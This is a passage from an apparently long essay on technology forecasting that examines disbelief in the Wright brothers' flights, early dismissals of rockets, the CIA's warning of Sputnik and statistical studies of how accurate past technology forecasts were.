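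This explains the first reply better than the later ones. In October 1905 the brothers offered the army a contract under which it would accept a machine only after a flight of at least 25 miles. The Board replied with the same stock paragraph and asked for drawings. When the brothers asked what the machine would have to do, the Board said it did not care to set any requirements until somebody produced a machine that could fly level and carry an operator, although the brothers had offered to prove "whenever desired" that they could do this.

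The Board was right to want to see a flight before buying, but it never tried to arrange one. If the Wrights were frauds, a conditional contract would have taken only a little of an officer's time. Even a one percent chance that they were telling the truth was good reason to pay for a train ticket to Dayton.

The British War Office took more interest, but it insisted that its attaché see the machine fly before it signed anything. The attaché explained that the War Office already had many descriptions of aeroplane flights from supposed witnesses, and it had reason to distrust them because earlier reports had been false. The brothers also had reason to refuse a demonstration until a buyer had agreed to pay if the machine performed as promised, since a trained observer might learn how it worked without paying. The two sides exchanged letters for nearly two years before Britain declined in December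 1906.

### *Scientific American* and the silence of the newspapers

*Scientific American* accepted the first flight, reporting in June 1904 that the Wrights' machine had flown successfully at Kitty Hawk. Its doubts began when a Paris newspaper published the brothers' own list of their long flights of 1905. The magazine responded on 13 January 1906 with *The Wright Aeroplane and Its Fabled Performances*.

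*The Wright Aeroplane and its Fabled Performance* (Van Hare, 2016) quotes the editorial at length. The editors pointed out that Langley had never successfully launched his man-carrying machine and that his unmanned models had never flown more than a mile. They asked why Americans would offer such an invention to France before their own government. They found it hardest to believe that American reporters, who they said would come down the chimney if the door was locked, had missed flights of 24 miles near a fairly large town.

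The question about France was reasonable, because the public didn't know that the army had turned the brothers down. The strength of the argument from silence depends on how likely a real flight was to become widely known. If a real 24-mile flight had a 95% chance of becoming widely known, silence would be twenty times as probable with a bluff as with a real flight (1 ÷ 0.05). But if editors dismissed such reports without checking, and the inventors avoided publicity, a real flight might have had only an even chance of becoming known. Silence would then be only twice as probable with a bluff, which is weak evidence of one.

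Some newspapers had also covered the flights. The *Dayton Daily News* reported on 5 October 1905 that the Wrights were making sensational flights every day, and the *Cincinnati Post* repeated the story the next day. The editor of *Scientific American* had also had Root's account of the 1904 flights for about a year.

Many of the doubters were relying on one another. Kelly, then a young reporter eleven miles from the pasture, read about the flights in a village weekly but did not investigate, because he assumed the Dayton papers would have carried a true story. Their editors had left it out because they didn't believe it. Most of the editors who printed nothing had probably never considered the question, though their silence looked like many separate judgements.

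Unlike the army, *Scientific American* investigated the brothers' claims. In March 1906 the brothers gave the Aero Club of America the names of seventeen people who had seen them fly, among them a bank president, two druggists and a farmer. The magazine sent questions to all seventeen and received eleven replies. *The Wright Aeroplane and Its Performances*, published on 7 April 1906, accepted the long flights, less than three months after the magazine's article mocking them. In December an editorial credited the brothers with "the first successful aeroplane flying-machine". The magazine was right to demand better evidence in January and deserves credit for collecting some, but it was wrong to do nothing with Root's report for a year.

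### The argument in Paris

The French had followed the Wrights' gliding since 1903, when Chanute lectured in Paris, and soon began building copies of the 1902 glider. The copies flew badly. Kelly says the builders had tried to improve the design without the brothers' wind-tunnel figures, and that some suspected Chanute of misleading them. American Heritage's *How Wilbur Wright Taught Europe To Fly* adds that the builders concluded the Wrights had achieved nothing significant. No European built a machine that could stay up for a full minute until November 1907. French builders who had worked hard at the problem and failed may well have found it hard to believe that two bicycle makers had solved it.

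On 29 December 1905 the aviation committee of the Aéro-Club de France met to hear a letter from Henry Weaver, an Ohio manufacturer who had questioned witnesses in Dayton. Ernest Archdeacon, who had paid for some of the French gliders, presided. Members asked why the American papers had printed nothing and who was financing the brothers. The brothers had no backer because they did most of the work themselves. The sceptics accepted that Weaver was sincere but insisted that somebody had fooled him.

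The French committee was also certain that 12 horsepower could not lift a man. This was its only technical argument, and the brothers had answered it in a letter to a French editor two weeks earlier. The brothers wrote that a well-designed machine could carry 30 kilograms for each horsepower. At that rate, 12 horsepower would support 360 kilograms, slightly more than the 1903 machine weighed with its pilot. The committee could not have checked the figure without good data on wings, which the French lacked.

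Only four of those present seemed to believe Weaver, and they hardly dared to speak. One of them, the journalist Robert Coquelle, had been to Dayton. When someone asked whether he believed the stories, he said "I do" in a low voice. Wright had already guessed that sceptical friends were laughing at another of the four, the army captain Ferdinand Ferber. Fear of ridicule may also have kept the students in the 1968 smoke-filled room experiment in their seats.

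The French government took the Wrights more seriously than the club did. In February 1906, when war over Morocco looked possible, the War Ministry deposited 25,000 francs towards a price of a million, and in March it sent a commission to Dayton. The crisis passed while the commission was still there. Officials in Paris began asking for more, including flights at 1,000 feet, though the brothers had never flown much above 100, and the deal lapsed in April. Disbelief was therefore only part of the reason the deal failed, since the government had been willing to gamble on a doubtful machine while it expected war.

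In November 1906 the owner of the *New York Herald* sent a reporter to Dayton, where he interviewed witnesses and confirmed the flights. The paper's Paris edition printed parts of his articles, then published an editorial saying that Europeans were curious but still sceptical. In February 1907 it declared that the Wrights were "either flyers or liars", although its own reporter had confirmed the flights three months earlier.

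### How far the brothers' secrecy was to blame

Kelly, whose account of these years had Orville's approval, denies that the brothers were secretive. He thinks American journalists invented that excuse because they were embarrassed at missing the story. He has a good case for 1904, when the brothers invited the press and flew beside a tramline, a road and a railway.

Wilbur Wright's letters show that the brothers did not want spectators in 1905. On 19 October he told Chanute that "we have never had any intention of showing the machine" before agreeing terms for its sale. He complained of friends whom they had "unwisely permitted" to watch, and said they had stopped flying because of the report in the *Daily News*. A crowd had gone to the pasture after reading it but saw no flying. A reporter then offered a friend of the brothers $50 to tell him when they would next fly. They made one short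 flight on 16 October and did not fly again until 6 May 1908.

Just as the press began to take an interest, the brothers gave it nothing to see. They had released no photographs of the powered machine, according to The Automotor Journal (1906). They had reason to be secretive, because their American patent was not granted until 1906 and French rivals had already been quick to copy a published design. But they were asking $200,000 for a machine they would neither fly nor let people examine, which is much how a swindler would have had to behave.

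Rumour made the Wrights seem more secretive than they were. Coquelle wrote that they had suppressed a newspaper article about their flights, but Kelly says Coquelle made the story up. Alexander Graham Bell repeated it as fact in *Letter to Mabel*.

The causes of disbelief changed over time. In 1904 anybody could have watched, but editors stayed away because they thought flight impossible or unimportant and because the one demonstration had gone badly. After October 1905 there were no flights to watch. About sixty people had seen one by then, but most were neighbours and tradesmen unknown in Paris or Washington. Even Chanute, whose word would have counted, could not vouch for the long flights. Wright reminded him in January 1906 that he had not seen them.

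### Who believed, and on what evidence

Root had seen the machine fly, but most of the other early believers had not. Ferber had built gliders and had corresponded with Chanute and the Wrights since about 1901. He knew how far their gliding had advanced, so he found powered flight easier to believe. In May 1905 he asked what a machine would cost. Patrick Alexander, a member of the British Aeronautical Society, had visited the brothers in 1902 and again in April 1905. That autumn he told an acquaintance in Paris that he strongly believed in the flights.

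Frank Lahm, an American balloonist, asked his brother-in-law, Weaver, to investigate the Wrights' claims. Weaver arrived in Dayton on 3 December 1905 thinking the Wrights had a dispute with Lahm over the price of a glider. Orville took him to meet a family named Billman, whose four-year-old ran around the room imitating the propellers. Weaver joked that the boy couldn't be a bribed witness. He also spoke to Amos Stauffer, a farmer who had kept cutting corn during the flight of 5 October and thought the machine would never stop. Weaver cabled Paris the same day that the claims were "completely verified."

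Early belief in the Wrights is weak evidence of good judgment, because someone who believed every inventor would also have believed them, and people would now remember that success and forget the frauds he fell for. The case of Commandant Bonel, who led the French commission of 1906, is better evidence that careful inquiry worked. He had watched the French government test an unsuccessful machine by Clément Ader and was convinced that no heavier-than-air machine had ever flown or ever could. He spoke no English and relied on his companions to explain everything, but after meeting witnesses and seeing photographs, he became the most enthusiastic member of the party.

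Nearly everyone known to have gone to Dayton to investigate came back convinced, even without seeing a flight, but most of the doubters in Paris and Washington had not gone. By April 1906, when *Scientific American* published the witnesses' accounts, there was no longer a good reason to doubt that the Wrights had flown, though a buyer could still reasonably ask to see the machine perform.

### Le Mans, August 1908

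American officials changed their minds before the public did. In February 1908 the army signed a contract to buy a machine for $25,000 if it passed trials, much the same kind of deal it had refused to discuss in 1905. In April the brothers returned to Kitty Hawk to practise, and when they began flying in May, reporters watched from a distance. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's chronology, *Wilbur and Orville Wright*, quotes *Scientific American*'s conclusion that there could be "no further doubt" of the brothers' ability to fly.

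Wilbur went to France to demonstrate the machine, and while he was repairing it, one Paris newspaper remarked that the bluff was continuing. On 8 August he was ready to fly at a racecourse near Le Mans. Dayton History Books' *When Wilbur Wright Won France* describes Archdeacon in the grandstand, explaining to his neighbours what was wrong with the design. Wilbur took off, made wide turns left and then right, and landed after 1 minute 45 seconds. Edouard Surcouf, a balloonist who had doubted the Wrights, called disbelieving them the greatest error of the century. Louis Blériot, who flew across the English Channel a year later, said their machine was superior to the French ones.

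The flight lasted about a twentieth as long as the one of 5 October 1905, but it showed the French how well an aeroplane could turn. They already knew that flight was possible, because Henri Farman had flown more than a mile in France that March. French pilots, afraid of crashing, kept their wings level and skidded round with the rudder, while Wilbur tilted his machine into the turn. People who understood the difficulty could see within seconds that he had years of practice. On 21 September he flew for an hour and a half.

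### Failing to predict and failing to believe

In October 1906 *Scientific American* printed a long letter from J. C. Press, a reader in Connecticut, who argued that "man may fly within a few years". He quoted the editor of *Collier's Weekly*, who doubted that people would ever fly. Even Press, the more optimistic of the two, was predicting something the Wrights had first done almost three years earlier.

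To predict flight in 1901, people had to judge how hard the remaining problems were, and even Wilbur, who knew them best, said in a low moment that they might take fifty years. By 1906 the question was whether to trust a report that the Wrights had flown, which anyone could check by going to Dayton for a day. Forecasters can allow for uncertainty about an invention by giving a wider range of dates, but this would not have helped the members of the Aéro-Club, who needed to look harder at evidence they already had.

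A mistaken belief about what is possible can lead people to reject accurate news. Kumler left the flights out of his newspaper because he already thought flight impossible. A government that disbelieves reports of aeroplanes may leave its army about as unprepared as one that never foresaw them.

Yudkowsky's remark that esteemed intellectuals still called flight impossible four years after the first aeroplane flew describes a failure of belief. The best-documented denials that flight was possible date from 1905 and 1906, two or three years after the first flight, and came from editors and club members more than from scientists. Later doubters mostly questioned whether the Wrights had flown, not whether anyone could. The episode is good evidence that an invention can exist for years while people who follow the subject closely deny it. We can learn very little from it about how well those people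 could have forecast the invention, because it already existed when they denied it.

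## Who was surprised by spaceflight and Sputnik

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. It was a metal ball 22 inches across that weighed about 180 pounds, and anyone with a suitable radio could hear it beeping overhead. The launch shocked Americans who had taken their country's technical lead for granted. Many people had seen spaceflight coming, but writers often tell the story of Sputnik alongside famous dismissals of rockets, which makes it seem that hardly anyone had. The famous sceptics were also not all doubting the same thing.

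### The *New York Times* on Goddard's rocket

In January 1920 newspapers learned that Robert Goddard, a physicist at Clark University in Massachusetts, was working on a rocket that might reach the Moon and set off a flash there for astronomers to see. Headlines collected by Clark University include "Modern Jules Verne Invents Rocket to Reach Moon" and, in the *New York Times*, "Hopes to Reach Moon With a Giant Rocket". By February the papers were giving the destination as Mars, and people were volunteering to go.

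The *Times* editorial of 13 January came in the middle of this excitement. *In 1920 The New York Times Didn't Understand Vacuums* reproduces its opening, in which the writer called Goddard's rocket a "practicable, and therefore promising device" for reaching the top of the atmosphere. The writer wrongly thought that a rocket needs air to push against and so can't work in space, though Newton's laws had settled the question more than two centuries earlier. A rocket moves forward because it throws gas backwards, much as a skater rolls backwards after throwing a heavy ball. It works slightly better in a vacuum, where no air holds back the exhaust.

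In the closing lines, which the blog We Love Garrett Reisman (2008) transcribes, the writer still allowed that a rocket with enough speed before it left the atmosphere "may reach the moon". This was a small concession, because a rocket needs about 11 kilometres per second to get there, and reaching that speed in the first 100 kilometres would take an average acceleration about 60 times that of gravity. The writer, a journalist, made a mistake about physics that a physicist could have corrected the same day. The editorial denied that rockets can work in a vacuum, but it didn't forecast when people would reach space.

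The paper printed a correction on 17 July 1969, the day after Apollo 11 left for the Moon. Gizmodo's *The Greatest Newspaper Correction Ever Written* points out that the correction didn't mention the launch. By then rockets had been working in space for more than twenty years.

### Woolley's "utter bilge"

In January 1956 the astronomer Richard Woolley landed in London after a 36-hour journey from Australia, shortly before becoming Astronomer Royal, the head of Britain's Royal Observatory. According to TIME's *Utter Bilge?*, reporters asked him about the prospects for interplanetary travel, and he replied, "It's utter bilge." He said he didn't think anybody would ever put up enough money for it, and asked what good it would do. The columnist Pharos (1956) congratulated him in *The Spectator* that week for attacking "all this talk of interplanetary travel".

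Woolley therefore doubted that travel between planets was useful or affordable. In a letter to *Times Higher Education*, the astronomer Mike Dworetsky gives a version in which Woolley added that going to the Moon would cost as much as a major war. That was a good estimate, since Apollo cost about $25 billion and the United States had spent about $30 billion on the Korean War. Dworetsky says Woolley knew that small satellites were coming and failed only to imagine that a great power would spend so much on prestige. Bohr had made a similar mistake in 1939, when he didn't expect any country to make the effort that a bomb required.

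People soon changed the quotation. According to Hansard's *Space Exploration*, a member of Parliament quoted it as "all bunk" in December 1961. Today in Science History's *Sir Harold Spencer Jones Quotes* credits "Space travel is bunk" to Woolley's predecessor and dates the remark to two weeks before Sputnik.

When asked after Sputnik whether he stood by his remark, Woolley answered, "It depends what you mean by utter bilge", according to the Adam Smith Institute's *Reasons for optimism*, which gives no source. He explained himself better in a note from about 1958, reprinted in Wilkins (2009), *A Personal History of the Royal Greenwich Observatory at Herstmonceux Castle*. Woolley argued that the £9 million proposed for British satellite research would more than pay for an observatory better than any in existence. He also doubted that anyone could soon operate a large telescope in a satellite,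 and he was right, since the Hubble Space Telescope was not launched until 1990.

But Woolley had gone much further twenty years before. daviddarling.info's *Cleator, P(hilip) E(llaby) (1908–1994)* quotes his March 1936 *Nature* review of a book by Cleator, a founder of the British Interplanetary Society. Woolley dismissed shooting rockets into space as "essentially impracticable" because he thought the difficulties were so fundamental. Cleator had reminded readers that people once thought aeroplanes impossible. Bhabha later used the same kind of argument about fusion, but in Cleator's case the conclusion was correct.

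The greatest difficulty in 1936 was the amount of fuel. Ignoring gravity and air resistance, a rocket that starts from rest obeys this rule, where ln is the natural logarithm:

final speed = exhaust speed × ln(starting mass ÷ final mass)

Reaching orbit takes roughly 9 kilometres per second, including an allowance for gravity and air resistance. If the exhaust leaves at 2 kilometres per second, about the exhaust speed of the German V-2 rocket in the 1940s, the rocket has to weigh 90 times as much at the start as at the end. With exhaust at 3 kilometres per second, the ratio falls to 20, which leaves only 5% of the starting weight for the engines, tanks and cargo.

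Engineers avoid this problem by dropping parts of the rocket as they empty. If three stages each add 3 kilometres per second, each stage only has to burn fuel until the rocket weighs about 37% of its weight when that stage ignited. Rocket enthusiasts knew both the rule and this method well before 1936, so Woolley could have worked out that the difficulties were enormous but not fundamental.

Woolley's opinion may have done harm. In *Richard van der Riet Woolley 1906-1986*, McCrea thinks people should forget the airport remark, but he reports a belief that Woolley's later attitude held back British space science. Wilkins, who worked under Woolley and admits to a personal grudge, recalls that the physicist Harrie Massey was scathing about the effects of Woolley's advice.

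### Bush's doubts about long-range missiles

Vannevar Bush, who had directed American scientific research during World War II, told a Senate committee in December 1945 that nobody could build a rocket accurate enough to carry an atomic bomb 3,000 miles and hit a chosen city. He thought this would remain impossible for many years and wished the public would stop thinking about it.

The Soviet Union first flew an intercontinental missile in August 1957, less than twelve years later. Bush had good reasons for caution, because the V-2 could fly only about 200 miles. The US Air Force didn't give the intercontinental missile high priority until March 1954. By then the hydrogen bomb was so powerful that a missile could miss by miles and still destroy a city, so builders no longer needed the accuracy Bush had thought out of reach. His advice to the public was worse than his estimate, because a weapon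 that might arrive in twelve years is worth thinking about from the start.

Other advisers took long-range rockets more seriously. In 1945, Theodore von Kármán, an expert on aerodynamics, wrote the report *Where We Stand* for the American air force (included in Gorn and von Kármán). One of its illustrations is titled "6000-Mile Rocket", and 6,000 miles is twice the range that Bush was discussing.

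### Clarke's failures of nerve and imagination

Arthur C. Clarke, the British science-fiction writer, tried to explain mistakes like these in *Profiles of the Future* (1962). In a *failure of nerve*, someone has all the relevant facts but won't accept what they imply. Clarke's examples include Newcomb's arguments against flight and Bush's testimony. In a *failure of imagination*, someone reasons correctly from the known facts but doesn't allow for a vital fact that nobody has discovered yet. Clarke's examples here include Rutherford's dismissal of atomic energy and the philosopher Auguste Comte's belief that people would never learn what the stars are made of.

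These mistakes need different remedies. Woolley could have avoided his failure of nerve in 1936 by working through the rocket equation. Rutherford could not have predicted fission by calculation. He could only have left some probability for discoveries that nobody had made yet. Some mistakes fit neither description well. Woolley's 1956 mistake, for example, was about politics, because he misjudged what governments would pay for.

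Hindsight bias also makes Clarke's categories easier to apply afterwards, and nerve is no guarantee of being right, as Bhabha's forecast shows.

Clarke chose the failed predictions in *Profiles of the Future*. He had belonged to the British Interplanetary Society since the 1930s, when, as Watson suggests in *Reaching for the Stars*, it seemed absurd. He had good reason to remember the people who had scoffed. He drew from his examples the rule that a distinguished but elderly scientist who calls something impossible is very probably wrong, but he didn't count the cases in which such scientists were right.

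Another list in the book is more useful for judging forecasts. Clarke separated inventions that people had long expected, such as flying machines and spaceships, from those that surprised everyone, such as X-rays and nuclear energy. His expected inventions also include immortality, invisibility and levitation, which have not been achieved.

### People who expected satellites

Clarke expected satellites but thought they would take longer to arrive than they did. In a February 1945 letter to the magazine *Wireless World*, he suggested that satellites high enough to stay above one point on the equator were perhaps half a century away. Later that year he proposed using them to relay radio signals around the world. The first satellite of this kind went up in 1964, about thirty years earlier than he had estimated.

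RAND made the opposite mistake. In 1946 its researchers projected that the United States could launch the first satellite in 1951, but the country didn't launch one until January 1958. Ryan and Keeley (2017), in *Sputnik and US Intelligence*, explain that supporters of a satellite lacked political influence and that the government didn't seriously consider one until 1950. As with the American fusion plan of 1976, the projected date depended on a commitment that the government didn't make.

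By the late 1940s, predictions of spaceflight were appearing in popular magazines and newspapers. Gatland (1947), in *Rocket Propulsion*, expected that military research would almost certainly lead to short piloted journeys into space. R. C. Wood, a clergyman and amateur astronomer, predicted in *Rocket to Moon Forecast* (1949) that the Americans would send a rocket to the Moon and back within ten years. A Soviet probe hit the Moon in September 1959, but no spacecraft returned from there for another nine years. Cornthwaite, in *Out of This World*, a New Zealand article of 1953, assumed that most readers would still think space travel impossible or too far off to happen in their lifetime.

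From 1955, readers could learn about plans for satellites from governments instead of enthusiasts. In October 1954, a meeting of scientists in Rome had called for satellites to be launched during the International Geophysical Year, a joint study of the Earth by nearly 70 countries that would run from July 1957 to December 1958. The White House announced in July 1955 that the United States would launch one, and the Soviet Union soon announced the same intention. So more than two years before Sputnik, anyone who followed the news could have known which two countries were trying to launch a satellite and roughly when they hoped to succeed.

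### What American intelligence predicted

The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) was following the Soviet plans closely. Ryan and Keeley's article, which appeared in the agency's own journal, traces its estimates:

| Date | What CIA officials or American intelligence estimates said |
|---|---|
| September 1954 | Launching a small satellite within three years is "almost certainly feasible" |
| December 1955 | The Soviets could launch a simple satellite by 1958 |
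| January 1956 | They could do it in late 1956 or early 1957 if they spared no expense |
| October 1956 | They could do it in early 1957 |
| March 1957 | They could do it during 1957 |

The first estimate came from Richard Bissell, a CIA official who wanted the United States to launch first. Sputnik went up three years and ten days after his memo. The estimate of January 1956 was too early, though it described what the Soviets could do if they gave the satellite priority, not what they would do. In a 1958 review, the CIA admitted the difference. It was proud of having said that the Soviets could orbit a satellite in 1957, "yet we had not predicted that the Soviets would".

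Ryan and Keeley distinguish *strategic warning*, that something is likely within a certain period, from *tactical warning* of the day or hour. The CIA had good strategic warning but had trouble predicting the launch date, partly because Soviet scientists gave conflicting signals. In April 1956 the CIA reported that Leonid Sedov, whom it took to be the programme's lead scientist, had said the satellites might not be ready in time. When asked whether they would announce the launch date, other Soviet delegates replied that American radar would detect the satellite within minutes.

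In April 1957 analysts saw signs that the Soviets were preparing a launch, but couldn't tell whether it would be a missile or a satellite. In July one Soviet scientist told another, "we will launch it this September or October." That month the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, wrote that his analysts didn't have enough evidence to say how probable any date was. On 30 September, four days before the launch, the agency circulated a Soviet scientist's comment that the satellite was still undergoing tests.

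Eloise Page, who collected scientific intelligence for the CIA, remembered a much more exact warning. She said her unit knew by May 1957 that the launch would fall between 20 September and 4 October, but a sceptical colonel refused to circulate the information because it came from the Soviets. She bet him a case of champagne and won. Ryan and Keeley found no report from before July that gave these months, so she may have remembered the warning as better than it was.

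The National Security Archive's *Starting to Crack a Hard Target* (2020) is harsher, saying that the United States missed practically every important Soviet breakthrough of the time, including the first missile tests and the Sputnik launches. The two accounts are compatible if "missed" means failing to detect or date the events. After the Soviets announced their missile test in August 1957, the CIA's deputy director could neither confirm nor deny it. Ryan and Keeley had a reason to present Sputnik as a success for their agency, but the estimates they quote were written before the launch. Herbert Scoville, who had led the agency's scientific analysts, was modest about them in 1961, telling trainees that "we guessed right" without hard facts.

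### Which part of Sputnik was a surprise

People who hadn't followed the announcements were surprised that a satellite existed at all. In a national survey a few months before Sputnik's launch, about half of American adults said they had heard nothing about satellites. Ryan and Keeley write that Americans panicked, but they rely mostly on newspaper coverage and politicians' statements, which may show more alarm than most people felt.

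The date surprised more people, though only officials had much reason to expect a launch that autumn. A Soviet scientist had told his country's press during the summer that it would come "in the next few months". On launch day, the *New York Times* ran a front-page story about a Soviet scientist's briefing on rockets that didn't mention Sputnik.

Americans were probably most upset that the satellite was Soviet. Their government had made a Soviet lead more likely in 1955 by choosing the navy's Vanguard rocket, which promised better instruments but wouldn't be ready before 1958. The army had proposed a rocket that could have been ready a year earlier. President Eisenhower admitted after Sputnik that the United States could already have had a satellite in orbit if it had merged its satellite project with its missile programmes. Most members of Congress hadn't heard the CIA's warnings. One from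 Ohio accused the agency of being "asleep at the switch", while the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee said the CIA had kept senior members completely informed.

Sputnik's weight, about 180 pounds, surprised the specialists too. The American Vanguard satellites were to weigh about 20 pounds, and Dulles had told the National Security Council in January 1957 that he had no firm information about the size of the Soviet ones. The weight mattered more than the radio signal because a rocket that could put 180 pounds into orbit might also carry a bomb to America.

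The launch didn't surprise Eisenhower, but he misjudged how people would react. Bissell had warned in 1954 about the psychological effect of a Soviet satellite, and Nelson Rockefeller, one of Eisenhower's advisers, called it in 1955 "a race that we cannot afford to lose". Eisenhower didn't see it as a race. Five days after the launch he told reporters that Sputnik did not raise his apprehensions "one iota", and the press didn't believe him. Better warning of the launch date would probably have changed little about what he did.

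### Were the insiders caught unaware?

Sputnik did not surprise the people who built it. Sergei Korolev, the chief designer, proposed a satellite to the Soviet government in 1954 and got approval in January 1956 to launch one the following year. He first planned a laboratory weighing more than a ton. When it fell behind schedule, he substituted a simple sphere so that the Americans wouldn't launch a satellite first.

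Sputnik is therefore a poor example of insiders being surprised. Its builders planned the launch, and foreign analysts who had never seen the rocket estimated the year fairly well. Bissell's memo gave more warning than the year or two that Yudkowsky allows even insiders, although it described only what was feasible.

By 1954, however, the remaining work was mostly engineering. Specialists knew how much speed a satellite needed and how to reach it in stages, and both governments were already paying for large rockets. Yudkowsky's argument is mainly about people who can't yet see how to build the thing. Clarke was closer to that situation when he made his guess in 1945. He understood the principle, but he had no large rocket and no government promising to build one. He is better evidence for Yudkowsky's argument than anyone who watched the Soviet programme in 1957, because he believed in satellites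 and still overestimated the wait by decades.

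## How often technology forecasts fail, and in which direction

Clarke's forecast for communications satellites was thirty years too late, and Bhabha's forecast for fusion power was at least fifty years too early. More examples of either mistake are easy to find. To learn how often forecasts fail, and in which direction, researchers have to collect cases without regard to how they turned out. If they start from old forecasts, they will miss inventions that nobody predicted, and if they start from inventions, they will miss predictions of things that were never built.

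Suppose forecasters in 1950 predicted that 60 technologies would arrive by 2000, that 30 of them did, and that 20 others arrived without anyone having forecast them. A researcher who starts from the forecasts will correctly find that half came true, but will miss the 20 surprises, so forecasters will look too optimistic. Starting instead from the 50 technologies that arrived, a researcher will correctly find that 40% were surprises. This count leaves out the 30 failed forecasts and makes forecasters look too pessimistic.

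Nearly all the published studies start from forecasts. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) admit that they did not count technologies that arrived without a forecast, and call this perhaps the most profound limitation of their work and of the field. Failing to foresee an enemy's weapon may hurt an army more than waiting for one that never comes. Some omissions are unavoidable because, as a commenter in the online discussion *Futurism's Track Record* points out, some inventions are hard even to conceive of beforehand.

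### Collections of old forecasts

*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compares predictions Americans made in that period with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. Predictions of a technology's effects were less accurate than predictions of the technology itself.

The best-known collection of technology forecasts is in *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener that listed 100 innovations as "very likely" before the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts rate each forecast on a five-point scale: "Bingo", "Okay", "Not Yet", "Oops" and "What?" About 45% had an average rating of "Okay" or better, which counted as accurate. The highest ratings went to cheap worldwide communication, the pervasive use of computers in business,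 satellite broadcasts to homes, and lasers. The lowest went to human hibernation, mining with nuclear explosives, and inexpensive missile defence.

*Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) examines how confident Kahn and Wiener were. They wrote that for each innovation on their list of 100, one could find a responsible opinion giving it a great likelihood, and that they would probably agree with 90–95% of these opinions. They described a shorter list of 25 "less likely" innovations as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five, which corresponds to probabilities between 17% and 83%. This implies a probability above 83% for each of the 100 likelier innovations, so at least 83 of them should have arrived. Muehlhauser concludes that Kahn and Wiener were hugely overconfident, though he acknowledges that the book is ambiguous about how far it was trying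 to predict anything.

Kott and Perconti found a much better record. They took 81 forecasts about land warfare in 2020 from five works of the 1990s, including a novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists judged whether each system already existed, and could give partial credit. A system counted if someone in any technologically developed country had built and fully tested it, offered it for sale or put it into use, even experimentally. The average score was 0.76. Kott and Perconti removed the forecasters' caveats, so "possible, if research succeeds" became "will be available". They also included contradictory forecasts, such as one that aircraft would carry electromagnetic guns and another that no aircraft or vehicle would have them.

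Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, applied a stricter rule to about 300 forecasts. A forecast counted as correct only if its date was off by no more than 30% of the predicted wait. An event forecast in 1990 for 2000, for example, had to happen between 1997 and 2003. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, applied the same rule to predictions at least ten years ahead about technology, population, the economy and other subjects. She had worked on the earlier study, and Muehlhauser's employer, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, commissioned the new one.

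| Study | Forecasts | What counted as right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wise | American predictions, 1890–1940 | Came true or was on the way | Under half |
| Albright | 100, made in 1967 | Panel judged that it had arrived by 2000 | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | About 300 on technology | Happened within 30% of the predicted wait | 38–39% up to ten years ahead, 14% beyond |
| Mullins | 435 on many subjects, 1964–2000 | Same rule, or within the forecaster's own range of dates | 35% (technology alone, 37%) |
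| Kott and Perconti | 81 on land warfare, 1991–2000 | System exists by 2020, with partial credit | 76% |

Much of the gap between 14% and 76% could come from the rules for scoring forecasts. In 1945, Clarke guessed that his satellites were half a century away, which pointed to 1995. Under the 30% rule, they had to arrive between 1980 and 2010, so the launch in 1964 makes his forecast a failure. It would be a success under a rule that required only that the satellites exist by 1995. Albright's study and Kott and Perconti's study used that kind of rule, so they can't detect the mistake Yudkowsky is worried about, because they would count a technology that came thirty years early as a correct forecast.

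### Early or late?

Fye and colleagues found that forecasters were as likely to overestimate the wait for an event as to underestimate it, and Mullins found the same for long-range forecasts. These findings are evidence against the claim that technologies usually come sooner than experts say, and also against the claim that they usually come later.

A forecast has a measurable error only if the predicted event has happened. After setting aside 12 extreme cases, Mullins had 423 forecasts and could calculate an error for 236 of them. On average, those events happened about a year earlier than predicted. The other 187 forecasts mostly concern events that had not happened when she checked, and many of those were already overdue. If the overdue events count as late, the forecasts were too optimistic overall.

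The forecasts that came from asking experts show most clearly how the choice of cases can change the conclusion. Nearly all of them come from a study that the RAND researchers Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer published in 1964. Mullins kept 58 expert forecasts in her main analysis. The 19 that came true did so about six years earlier than predicted, on average, so someone who looked only at those would conclude that experts are pessimists. But the other 39 had not come true at all, and someone who looked at all 58 would probably conclude that experts promise too much.

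Even the six-year figure may be too high. In 1964 the experts predicted that armies would have a lightweight, rocket-type personal weapon by 1984, although soldiers had been carrying bazookas since 1942. Mullins's team suspected that it had misunderstood such forecasts, and any left in the sample would make the experts look more pessimistic than they were.

Wise found no significant difference in failure rate between predictions of change and predictions that things would stay as they were. If people generally underestimated technology, predictions of no change should have failed more often. The result therefore gives no support to the idea that Americans of the period were systematically too pessimistic. It does not prove that overestimates and underestimates were equally common, because predictions of change may have been bolder.

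### Do experts forecast better?

Technical training seems to have helped forecasters surprisingly little. Wise found at best a weak relation between accuracy and general technical expertise, and no relation between accuracy and expertise in the field being forecast.

Mullins compared forecasting methods and found that forecasts extending a measured trend succeeded 48% of the time, while those based on expert opinion succeeded 16% of the time. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because about half of the trend forecasts came from a United Nations report on urban and rural populations, which change slowly and predictably, whereas the RAND experts were trying to predict developments such as general immunisation and "sophisticated, high-IQ machines".

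Fye and colleagues found that events forecast by experts eventually happened more often than those forecast by any other method, but that quantitative methods predicted dates more accurately. The finding about experts agrees with several famous cases. Clarke was right that satellites would relay radio signals, and Wilbur Wright expected people to fly someday even when he was most discouraged. However, Mullins's later sample does not confirm it, since only a third of its expert forecasts came true at all.

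The accuracy of a forecast seems to depend more on its subject than on who makes it. About 80% of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts on computers and communication were right, compared with less than half in the other fields. The military forecasts about sensing, communication and other uses of information scored 0.87, while those about weapons, vehicles and armour scored 0.65. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots did better than others, but could not explain the difference from their data. Albright suggests that by 1967 computing power had been rising and its cost falling long enough for forecasters to extend the trend. Schnaars had made the same exception for computing in *Megamistakes*.

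### Does accuracy fall with distance?

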